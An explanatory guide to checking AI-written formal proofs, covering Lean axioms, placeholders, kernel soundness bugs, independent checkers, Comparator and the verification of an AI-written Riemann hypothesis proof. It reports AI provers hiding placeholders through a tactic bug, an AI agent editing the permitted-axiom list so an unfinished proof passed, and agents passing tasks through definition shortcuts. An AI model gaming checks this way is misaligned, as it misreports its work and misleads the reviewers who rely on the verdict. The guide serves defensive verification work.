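# How to check formal proofs and specifications written by AI

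## What a machine-checked proof shows and what is left to the reviewer

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in enough detail that a computer can check every step. People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, a program with its own exact language for definitions, statements and proofs. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians. People also use proof assistants to prove that software behaves as it should.

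For decades formal proofs were rare because they took so much labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, required some 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Then AI systems learned to write formal proofs. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one of Fermat's Last Theorem that its model Claude had produced in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. By November a rerun took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

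Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, and nobody needs to read the proof itself, since the computer checks every step. But the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the announcement claims. When people formalised proofs by hand, somebody usually found out whether it did along the way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to formalise research papers, yet still credits careful human formalisation with perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces the author to think about how best to state it. When an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, it is possible that no human has thought about any of them.

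### A very small theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, from an introduction for programmers, Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The word `theorem` introduces the theorem, and `two_eq_two` is its name. The author can choose any name, and calling the theorem `riemann_hypothesis` would not change what it proves. The formal statement, 2 = 2, is between the colon and `:=`. The proof comes after `by`. Here it is a single command, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which proves that a thing equals itself.

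`rfl` is a tactic, a command that builds part of a proof. Other tactics run long, complex searches, and any of them may have bugs. These bugs do little harm because whatever a tactic produces goes to the kernel, a small program that, according to the Lean reference manual, "does nothing other than check proof terms" (a proof term is the finished proof in Lean's most basic language). If the proof is faulty, the kernel rejects it. A reviewer therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the much larger body of software around it.

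There are two ways to get a theorem past the kernel without proving it, and neither requires a bug. One is to use the placeholder `sorry`. If `sorry` replaces `rfl` in a proof, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, even if the theorem is 2 = 3. Authors often use `sorry` legitimately, for parts of a proof they haven't written yet.

The other way is to add an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given. Abramov adds the axiom 2 = 3 and derives 2 + 2 = 6 from it. Replacing every 2 in the goal with a 3 turns 2 + 2 = 6 into 3 + 3 = 6, which `rfl` proves because both sides compute to the same number. Lean correctly reports no error, because 2 + 2 = 6 does follow from 2 = 3. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and the Lean community's guidelines page *Did you prove it?* treats a proof as incomplete if it depends on any user-made axiom or on a placeholder.

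Most proofs build on a library. For Lean that is Mathlib, which by Hales's figures has 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A reviewer has more reason to care about the definitions than the theorems, because the kernel checks the theorems but can't check that the library's definition of a continuous function, for example, matches what mathematicians mean by the term. Human reviewers have looked at whether Mathlib's definition does, and many people have since used it and would probably have noticed a mistake. A local definition that an author or an AI system writes for a single project lacks that history of review and use.

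### Stating something and proving it

It is possible in Lean to write down a statement without proving it, and the statement need not be true. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a long effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, gave an example on a blog in November 2026, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With the name shortened and the variables in a different order, it is this:

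```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

`def` introduces a definition, and `Prop` marks what it defines as a statement. ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The full statement is that for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ.

That statement is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat's claim was about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If n = 3 and a = b = c = 0, then a³ + b³ and c³ are both 0, while the statement requires them to differ.

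Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all zero would not be enough, because the equation also holds when a = 0 and b = c = 7, since 0ⁿ + 7ⁿ = 7ⁿ for every n ≥ 3. The version in Mathlib excludes all these trivial solutions by requiring a, b and c each to be non-zero.

Lean compiles the faulty definition without an error, which shows only that it is a well-formed statement. A proof of that statement will not compile. In everyday speech, mathematicians use "theorem" to mean either the statement alone or the statement together with its proof. In Lean, the statement and the proof are separate objects, and a reviewer has to ask about both.

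Buzzard's mistake would eventually come to light, because every attempt at a proof would fail. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are worse. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a Lean version of the Goldbach conjecture that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The Lean version replaces the conjecture's exact equation with a subtraction, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement as written is true. But it has almost nothing to do with Goldbach. In a recount over 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one.

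A successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right, but it is better evidence against some errors than others. The Xena Project post relies on such evidence for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups and that the company Axiom formalised in autumn 2026. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions in Axiom's statement, and he considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that they are correct. His reasoning works for errors that leave a group off the list. If the definition of one group were wrong, the true group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But a list with too much on it would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error.

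Software raises the same difficulty in a sharper form. A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do. The home page of Lean has a short program for the factorial, n! = 1 · 2 · … · n, and a one-line specification to go with it:

```
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < n !
```

One specification for a factorial program is that the output is greater than 0 for every input n. Testers could try a million inputs, but a proof covers every possible input. Yet a program that always returns 1 also meets this specification. The home page also has a proof that every number from 1 to n divides n!, which rules out the program that always returns 1, because 2 does not divide 1. A program that returns twice the factorial still satisfies both properties. The proof guarantees exactly what is in the specification, and most software has no textbook formulation, like Fermat's, to compare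 the specification with.

### What "verified" can mean

All of this makes "verified" a slippery word. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, find three questions inside it:

- Does the proof follow? That is, does every step obey the rules, from the axioms to the formal statement? A machine answers this, at a cost that is falling towards zero.
- Does the formal statement, with every definition it rests on, mean what people claim it means? This takes a person who knows both the mathematics and the formal language, and the cost per statement stays about the same however many statements arrive.
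- Does the result matter? Is it new, and does it move its field forward? A research community settles this over time.

Whether a proof is valid, whether the theorem means what it appears to mean, and whether it is important are separate questions. The theorem 2 = 2 has a valid proof and means what it appears to mean, but it is of no interest. The fake Goldbach theorem also has a valid proof, but its meaning is wrong. Nothing in a Lean file shows whether a theorem is important, so a reviewer of the formal text can leave that judgment to referees and readers, who have always made it.

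It is harder for a machine to check whether a formal statement means what its writer intended. Kallel and El Louadi return to James Fetzer's 1988 argument about program verification. Fetzer held that a formal proof connects formal objects with one another, but that the link between a formal object and what it represents outside the formal system is not a formal relation, so no derivation can establish it. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no machine could check this link, even in principle. Even if that conclusion is too strong, the kernel does not check the link.

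*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means, and claims to answer only the first. It also divides proofs into "honest" ones, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which may be designed to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs with the malicious ones. It makes sense to treat them this way even if the AI system doesn't intend to deceive. A system that tries very many ways to get a proof accepted may find one that exploits a loophole, and the checks should hold up in that case too.

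### Four questions to ask of a Lean project

For somebody with an actual project to assess, Buzzard's post offers a working list. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows the same list, in the same order:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

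The first check is whether the formal statement matches its informal source, and it is the only one that needs a human reader. A Lean expert can check a line like the Fermat example in a moment, but the mismatch can be cruder than a forgotten zero. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of them with some Lean code. According to the Xena Project post, the code for about 38 results does not state the paper's main theorem, and in some of these cases it covers only intermediate results. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise; in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised formalisations of "many of the proofs". But a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper could easily assume that the main theorem has been formalised. Buzzard expects most of the collection to pass all four tests and complains only that nobody has yet run them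 on many of the papers.

The skill this takes is within reach. Taylor found that about ten hours of class in a university course on Lean were enough to check with confidence that AI had formalised the right theorems, despite being, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the course. However, the theorems came from Taylor's own papers, so Taylor already knew what they were supposed to mean. An outside reviewer has to learn that as well.

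Compiling means running the whole project through Lean without errors. This is routine for a small project, but Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic had lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files. The Lean community guidelines add two conditions that are easy to overlook. The author should publish a full project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, because Lean changes every month and a standalone file that compiles today may fail later. The build must also include the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the project can compile without Lean checking the proof.

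A project can state a theorem correctly and build without errors, yet not prove that theorem. It may define Fermat's statement correctly and then prove a different theorem with a similar name, or prove the right theorem with a placeholder at the critical step. Lean's notation is also flexible enough that an author can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove a line that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. Reading the line more carefully will not expose this. Reviewers therefore use a program to compare the proved theorem with a clean copy of the statement. For the Fermat proof, such a comparison confirmed that Claude had proved Mathlib's version.

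The kernel that checks a proof's validity is software and can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let through a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture in July 2026. To guard against such bugs, people recheck the same proof with independent checkers, which are separately written programs.

In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities needed about a day to answer all four questions for a 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They were that quick partly because the hardest question was already settled, since Mathlib contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. When a theorem is new, or too specialised for Mathlib to include a statement of it, someone who knows the subject and reads Lean has to review the statement and all the local definitions it depends on.

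## Checking the proof itself: axioms, kernels and independent checkers

To find out whether the proof in a Lean project is valid, a reviewer can compile the project, look for placeholders, list the axioms, and then export the proof and recheck it with other programs. None of these steps requires knowledge of the mathematics. Each check finds problems that the easier ones miss.

### Compiling the project

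Opening a Lean project is riskier than opening a PDF, because Lean is a general programming language and a project can contain programs that run while Lean is still reading its files. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, building a project, or merely opening one of its files, can execute arbitrary code from the project or its dependencies. This is why Buzzard used a sandbox for the Fermat proof.

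Most proofs compile quickly. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service that the company Axiom runs for checking Lean proofs in bulk. In a test on 5,000 proofs of competition problems, the median proof took less than a second to check once Mathlib was in memory. At the other extreme, Buzzard could compile the Fermat proof only on the large machine that Anthropic lent. Anyone without similar hardware has to trust somebody who has it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) mentions a larger project, with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion.

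A successful build shows that the files are well-formed and that Lean rejected no proof step, but not that the proofs are complete. Xin and colleagues list three problems that are common in AI-generated proofs and that plain compilation accepts: placeholders, unsound axioms, and theorems the AI system has restated incorrectly.

### Searching for placeholders

Lean only warns about the placeholder `sorry`, so a project full of unfinished proofs can build without errors. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished theorems from real Lean projects, therefore does not rely on a successful build. When an AI system claims to have replaced a placeholder with a proof, the test software counts the placeholders that remain. The number must have fallen by exactly one, and the other unfinished goals must be unchanged.

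Searching the source text for the word "sorry" finds the placeholders that authors leave openly, but a tactic can also build a proof that contains a placeholder even though the word appears nowhere in the file.

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They ran three AI provers on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition, kept the proofs that compiled and passed a scan for `sorry`, and then checked which axioms each proof depended on. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, searching a tree of proof plans with up to 128 attempts per problem, produced 19 proofs that depended on a placeholder. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, give the total number of apparent successes as 44, so 25 survived the axiom check. When the same model wrote whole proofs without the tree search, the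 check removed 8. It removed none from the other two models.

The model's developers had reported the trick in 2025. In an older version of Lean, a tactic that searches for usable lemmas could, under certain conditions, leave a gap in a proof without reporting it, and the model had learned to exploit this. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher count to their search method, and the result is about one small model. But anyone who had published that model's score based only on compilation and a text search would have overstated it by three quarters.

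### Listing the axioms

Behind `sorry` is an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement whatever. The kernel accepts it because, as *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains, the kernel does not distinguish between axioms with a mathematical justification and axioms that stand in for a missing proof. This makes the axiom list a better test than a text search. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, traces the proof back through every lemma it uses and prints the axioms at the bottom. For a typical theorem the output looks like this:

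```
'my_theorem' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

These are Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`, short for propositional extensionality, makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace "n is divisible by 2" with "the last digit of n is even" wherever it occurs.
- `Quot.sound` is about quotients, which are new collections that mathematicians form by treating certain things as the same. On a clock face, 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock are the same hour. The axiom makes such things equal in the new collection.
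- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any collection that has one, without any rule for which member it is. Together with the other two axioms it gives the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

Depending on Lean's three standard axioms is not a flaw in a proof. In the Lean code for *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), 154 of 175 declarations depend on all three, and only 11 depend on none.

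The list of axioms can change even if the author hasn't edited the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers whose proof depends on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0. The newer release finds a different library proof for one tiny step, and that proof uses `Classical.choice`. The theorem means the same in both releases. A reviewer can ignore such a change unless the author has claimed that the proof doesn't use the axiom.

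A fourth name on the list needs an explanation. It may be `sorryAx`, an axiom that the author added, or an axiom that Lean recorded because the proof used a tactic called `native_decide`. This tactic settles a question by compiling and running a program, which is much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. But the result then depends on Lean's compiler and on the runtime, the supporting software that compiled programs use, so Lean records each use for reviewers to see.

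*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) describes how a bug in Lean allowed an invalid proof of the theorem. The security company Trail of Bits, where Ilunga works, was using an AI model to review Lean's code when it found a flaw in a text-handling function. For one extreme input, the compiled function returned a different result from its logical definition. The two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the proof as checked, but the axiom list had a fourth entry with `native_decide` in its name, so a reviewer who printed the list would have known where to look. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

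The axiom list has blind spots too. It contains only axioms, and an author can also assume something by making it a hypothesis of the theorem. Abramov's derivation of 2 + 2 = 6 from the axiom 2 = 3 could begin like this instead:

```
theorem two_add_two (h : 2 = 3) : 2 + 2 = 6
```

The part in brackets means "suppose that 2 = 3". The list correctly omits it, because the theorem now claims only that one equation follows from the other. A reader who looks only at the name and the conclusion could still miss the supposition. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a long AI-assisted project in quantum complexity theory in which the team turned an unproved result into an explicit hypothesis of this kind and had to rely on other checks and mathematical review to keep track of it.

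An automatic axiom check is only as reliable as its list of permitted axioms. In the same project, when the check failed on an unfinished proof, an AI agent added the placeholder to the list so that the proof would pass. A separate audit found the change fourteen minutes later. This was the only case recorded in the project, but it is a good reason to keep the list where the agent can't edit it.

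Checking the proof also can't detect shortcuts in definitions, because they change what the theorem says but leave the proof valid. The fake Goldbach theorem has this kind of fault. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in one group of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by means of a shortcut in a definition.

### Exporting the proof and checking it again

Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of every definition and theorem it has accepted. Normally nothing enters the environment without passing the kernel's check. But Lean also allows metaprogramming, which means writing programs that construct definitions and proofs. Such a program can add a theorem to the environment without sending it through the kernel, which makes an invalid proof look valid. AXLE's fast check does not defend against this, because it assumes that everything in the environment went through the kernel.

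Stricter tools replay the proof, passing each declaration to a kernel again. Xin and colleagues compared AXLE's check with two such tools on 1,000 real requests. SafeVerify was about ten times slower and Comparator 99 times slower at the median. They consider tampering rare in AI-generated proofs, and skipping the replay to save time makes sense for a service that has handled over 500 million requests. A single theorem meant for publication is worth replaying, because AXLE's median is under a second and even 99 times that is less than two minutes.

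To avoid relying on the rest of Lean, a reviewer can export the proof, which means writing all the definitions and finished proofs to a file that a separate program can read. That program needs no tactics and runs none of the project's code. Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, added a command for this, `lake check`. It exports the project and rechecks it with the official kernel, running both steps inside a sandbox.

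With the option `--paranoid`, the command also runs four independent checkers: nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust; lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro; and the newer con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the normal version might continue and give a wrong answer. The hope is that at least one of the others won't share a bug in the official kernel, but that hope failed in July 2026.

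### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample in nearly a century. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

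The bug was unrelated to Collatz, and by July 28 Kiran Gopinathan had reduced it to a short proof of `False`, which nobody can prove in Lean unless something is broken. A kernel that accepts a proof of `False` will accept a proof of any statement.

According to de Moura's postmortem, Lean's kernel omitted a check on one part of a complicated kind of data-type definition, so a meaningless expression there could go unchecked. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the expression, but metaprogramming can bypass that stage. Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but the copy in question had an unrelated bug that made it accept this particular kind of meaningless expression. That bug was already public, and a fix had been available for a week.

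It is odd that one proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested instead that the timing was due to models strong enough to find such bugs becoming available.

The developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send such definitions to the kernel. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's compiled files or its memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

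### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the affair called the whole practice of independent checking into question. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error, meaning an error that lets a false statement through, after a proof assistant's own kernel had missed it. Independent checking requires the proof assistant to build and store the complete proof, which takes a great deal of memory. Paulson compared this to towing a spare car everywhere, then breaking down and finding that the spare doesn't start either.

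Isabelle's design removes the need to keep the steps of a proof. Theorems are a protected type of data that only the kernel's rules of inference can create, so the existence of a theorem shows that the kernel checked each step.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, answers Paulson's objection without mentioning him. The false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and a copy of nanoda one week newer would have rejected it. More importantly, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the Lean kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found further programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These are the cases Paulson had been missing, although they came from a deliberate search and nobody had used them to publish a false theorem. The developers fixed all the bugs, added tests based on the Collatz exploit, and arranged for Lean's public proof-checking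 site to run an up-to-date nanoda by default.

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported that part of it from the official code. A second checker translated from the first is not very independent and adds little protection, even if it is written in a different language.

Paulson's other complaint, that Lean's kernel contains too much, is harder to dismiss. Isabelle builds recursive functions and complex data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles many of these itself, and the July bug was in one of those parts. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Lean's developers seem to agree at least in part, since they are now simplifying the kernel's logic and working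 on simpler kernels.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (December 2026) called it a theoretical concern that an AI system would exploit a kernel bug to avoid proving something. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. The shortcuts that AI systems have taken unasked were cruder, such as DeepSeek's hidden placeholders or the edited list of permitted axioms, so a reviewer with little time should print the axioms before trying more elaborate checks. But models have become very good at finding bugs, and one person's request is enough to produce another case like Collatz.

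### Checkers that come with a proof

Adding more checkers makes it less likely that a false proof will pass them all, but Breitner wanted a checker that could not accept a false proof. Breitner's first attempt, started with Claude on July 30, was a program that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on sets, but it was too slow for practical use. A verified checker avoids this slowdown because its author proves once, in advance, that it accepts only valid proofs.

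Claude wrote both the con-leche checker and its soundness proof in Lean, under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model translates each type in Lean into a set, and each object of that type into a member of the set. `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to become a member of a set that has none. Con-leche can therefore never accept a proof of `False`.

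This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof. Con-leche still executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

But the guarantee rests on several assumptions. One is that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner which shows that standard set theory translates into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. A version of that type theory translates back into set theory if one adds inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Set theorists have worked with them for about a century without finding a contradiction. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own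 consistency.

Another assumption is that the proof about con-leche is correct. The official Lean kernel checked it, which is slightly circular, but a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof depended on it. Because Claude wrote the proof, somebody also has to read the theorem and confirm that it matches what a checker should guarantee, as with any other AI-written proof.

The last weak point is the software that turns con-leche into a running program. The theorem is about con-leche's code as written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, including its arithmetic on very large numbers, could make the program behave differently. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A translation is useful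 here because the algorithm already has a proof and the remaining doubt is about the compiler. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs.

A verified lean4lean may soon join them. In October, de Moura expected its verification to be complete within months. In December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the work on the underlying theory, though nobody had published that work.

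Proof size is now a bigger obstacle than trust. De Moura warned in October that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of tens of millions of lines. He called for more compact export files and for checkers that can limit rechecking to what has changed. A month later, people nevertheless used con-leche on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The same problem in Rocq

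None of this is peculiar to Lean. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, built an AI system that writes proofs in Rocq about real-time scheduling, the mathematics of whether a computer will meet its deadlines. They refuse to accept either the agent's word or a successful compilation, since an agent might alter the theorem, weaken a definition or slip in an axiom. Every finished proof goes through three steps:

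1. Rocq must accept the file. Unlike a Lean file with `sorry` in it, a file with a goal left open by Rocq's equivalent, `admit`, fails at this step.
2. The body of the proof may contain only commands that advance the proof or ask questions about it. A command that adds an axiom, a definition or new notation leads to rejection.
3. Outside the body of the proof, the file must match a copy saved before the agent started. The only permitted change is to import one of two trusted libraries, and the agent cannot modify those.

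The audit runs in a separate process, so that nothing the agent did to its own copy of Rocq can affect the result. It is deliberately strict and may reject some valid proofs.

Liu and colleagues list everything they have to trust: the Rocq kernel, the compiler, the permitted tactics, the two libraries, the plugin that analyses the source file, and the audit script, which nobody has yet formally verified. The list is long because the audit examines the source file rather than the finished proof. A faulty tactic could therefore produce the effect of a forbidden command that never appears in the file. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command prints the axioms behind a finished proof, but it is not one of the three steps.

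Comparing the file with a saved copy shows whether an agent has replaced the theorem with an easier one. Lean's axiom list misses this change because `#print axioms` reports on whatever theorem has the given name. The list will be clean, and every independent checker will accept the proof of the easier theorem.

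## Confirming which theorem was proved

To catch an AI system that has swapped a theorem for an easier one, a reviewer needs a copy of the intended statement that the system could not have edited. In Lean this copy goes into a challenge file, a short file that contains the statement but no proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, three lines are enough:

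```
import Mathlib

theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The second states the theorem, using Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. The placeholder is acceptable here because this file is not meant to be a proof. The person or AI system with a proof supplies a separate file, the solution, which contains the same theorem and its proof.

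Two theorem statements can look identical but mean different things, so comparing them by eye isn't enough. For example, a project could replace Mathlib with a file that defines `RiemannHypothesis` as 2 = 2. Its theorem would look exactly like the one above, and `rfl` would prove it. To rule this out, a program has to compare the definitions of `RiemannHypothesis` in both projects. Mathlib's definition uses the zeta function, so the program also has to compare the definitions of the zeta function, then those of the complex numbers, and so on down to Lean's basic notions. If anything differs at any level, the match fails.

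### What Comparator does

The Lean FRO wrote a tool for this, Comparator, to support a series of AI mathematics competitions in which entrants had a reason to cheat. According to Lean FRO's *About*, it launched in June 2026. The user writes a short settings file that names the challenge, the solution, the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes what happens next:

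1. Comparator builds the challenge inside a sandbox and exports the result to a file.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It confirms that every declaration used in the challenge's statements is identical in the solution.
4. It confirms that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole solution through Lean's kernel again and, if the user wishes, through independent checkers.

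If the check succeeds, the kernel has accepted the solution's proof of exactly the statement in the challenge, and that proof uses only the permitted axioms. The reviewer keeps the settings file, so an AI agent can't quietly add the placeholder to the permitted axioms, as the agent in the quantum complexity project did.

The guarantee holds only if the reviewer controls the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings. The reviewer must not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because code that runs during compilation could have rewritten the challenge. The sandbox must also be secure. People usually download Mathlib in compiled form to save time, and they have to trust that download too. If somebody had altered a definition in it, the solution would still match the challenge, but both would use the wrong definition.

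In practice, authors often write the challenge file after the proof, on a computer that has already compiled everything. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* argues that this is still well worth doing because it produces a version of the statement that is easy to inspect and a thoroughly checked proof. That seems right for most projects, whose authors are more likely to make a mistake than to attack a reviewer's computer. If the stakes are high, someone else can repeat the run on a clean machine.

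The challenge file is most useful when it imports only Mathlib. If it imports definitions from the project under review, Comparator will confirm that the solution uses the same definitions, but it can't check whether they are any good. The Lean Language Reference calls Comparator with external checkers the "gold standard", but still lists human error in the challenge file, or a misleading presentation of the statement there, among the remaining risks.

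Challenges that require an answer as well as a proof need particular care, because they leave a definition for the solver to fill in. If the task is to find a number greater than 37, a solver can define the number as 38 and prove the inequality. If the task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis either way, the solver must define a statement, which is meant to be simply "true" or "false", and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could define the statement as the Riemann hypothesis itself, then trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's documentation requires a further check, possibly by a human, of any solution that fills in a definition.

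### The Riemann hypothesis, November 20 and 21

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It had about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. A four-page announcement came with it, but no paper explaining the argument, so mathematicians who wanted to know that day whether the proof was right had to rely on the Lean code alone.

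The release has five headline theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and another is the release's own restatement of it. The other three are about Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize the zeta function. The corresponding claim for these functions is called the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The challenge file contained all five statements, with a placeholder for each proof, and imported only Mathlib.

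Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public record of the checks as they finished. Andrew Sutherland, of MIT, had compiled the whole project by late afternoon, Greenwich time, and had most of the answers by ten that evening:

| Finished, November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
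| about 18:17 | Replay every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| 19:05 | nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | con-leche in compare mode | All five theorems match the challenge |
| about 21:55 | lean4lean on the compiled modules | Accepted |
| Still running at 22:05 | Comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels not finished |

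The axiom list for each of the five theorems contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files behind the proof with the official ones. They were identical byte for byte, which addresses the concern that the library had been altered.

Con-leche's compare mode does the same job as Comparator's matching step, but Breitner wrote it separately, so a bug in Comparator's matching would probably not affect con-leche's. The exported challenge has 51,692 declarations, although the statements take up only about twenty lines. The rest are the definitions the statements use and everything those definitions depend on. The proof has nearly 1.5 million declarations.

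Sutherland's record includes runs where a checker stopped without accepting the proof. Lean4lean stopped on five modules with heavy computations, then accepted them when Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. The newest con-leche did support it. When a checker stops without accepting a proof, a reviewer has to find out whether it found an error, reached a time or step limit, or does not support something in the proof.

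Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, so the proof's author and its reviewer relied on the same AI system. This would be a serious problem if the verdicts depended on Claude's opinion of the proof, but they came from the checkers, and Claude only started them and collected the results. Sutherland also published the exported proof, the logs, and a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash of the exported challenge matched one from somebody else's project. Anyone with a many-core machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can rerun con-leche on the export in a few minutes, after spending about two minutes building the newest version. They don't have to compile the proof's 175,187 modules.

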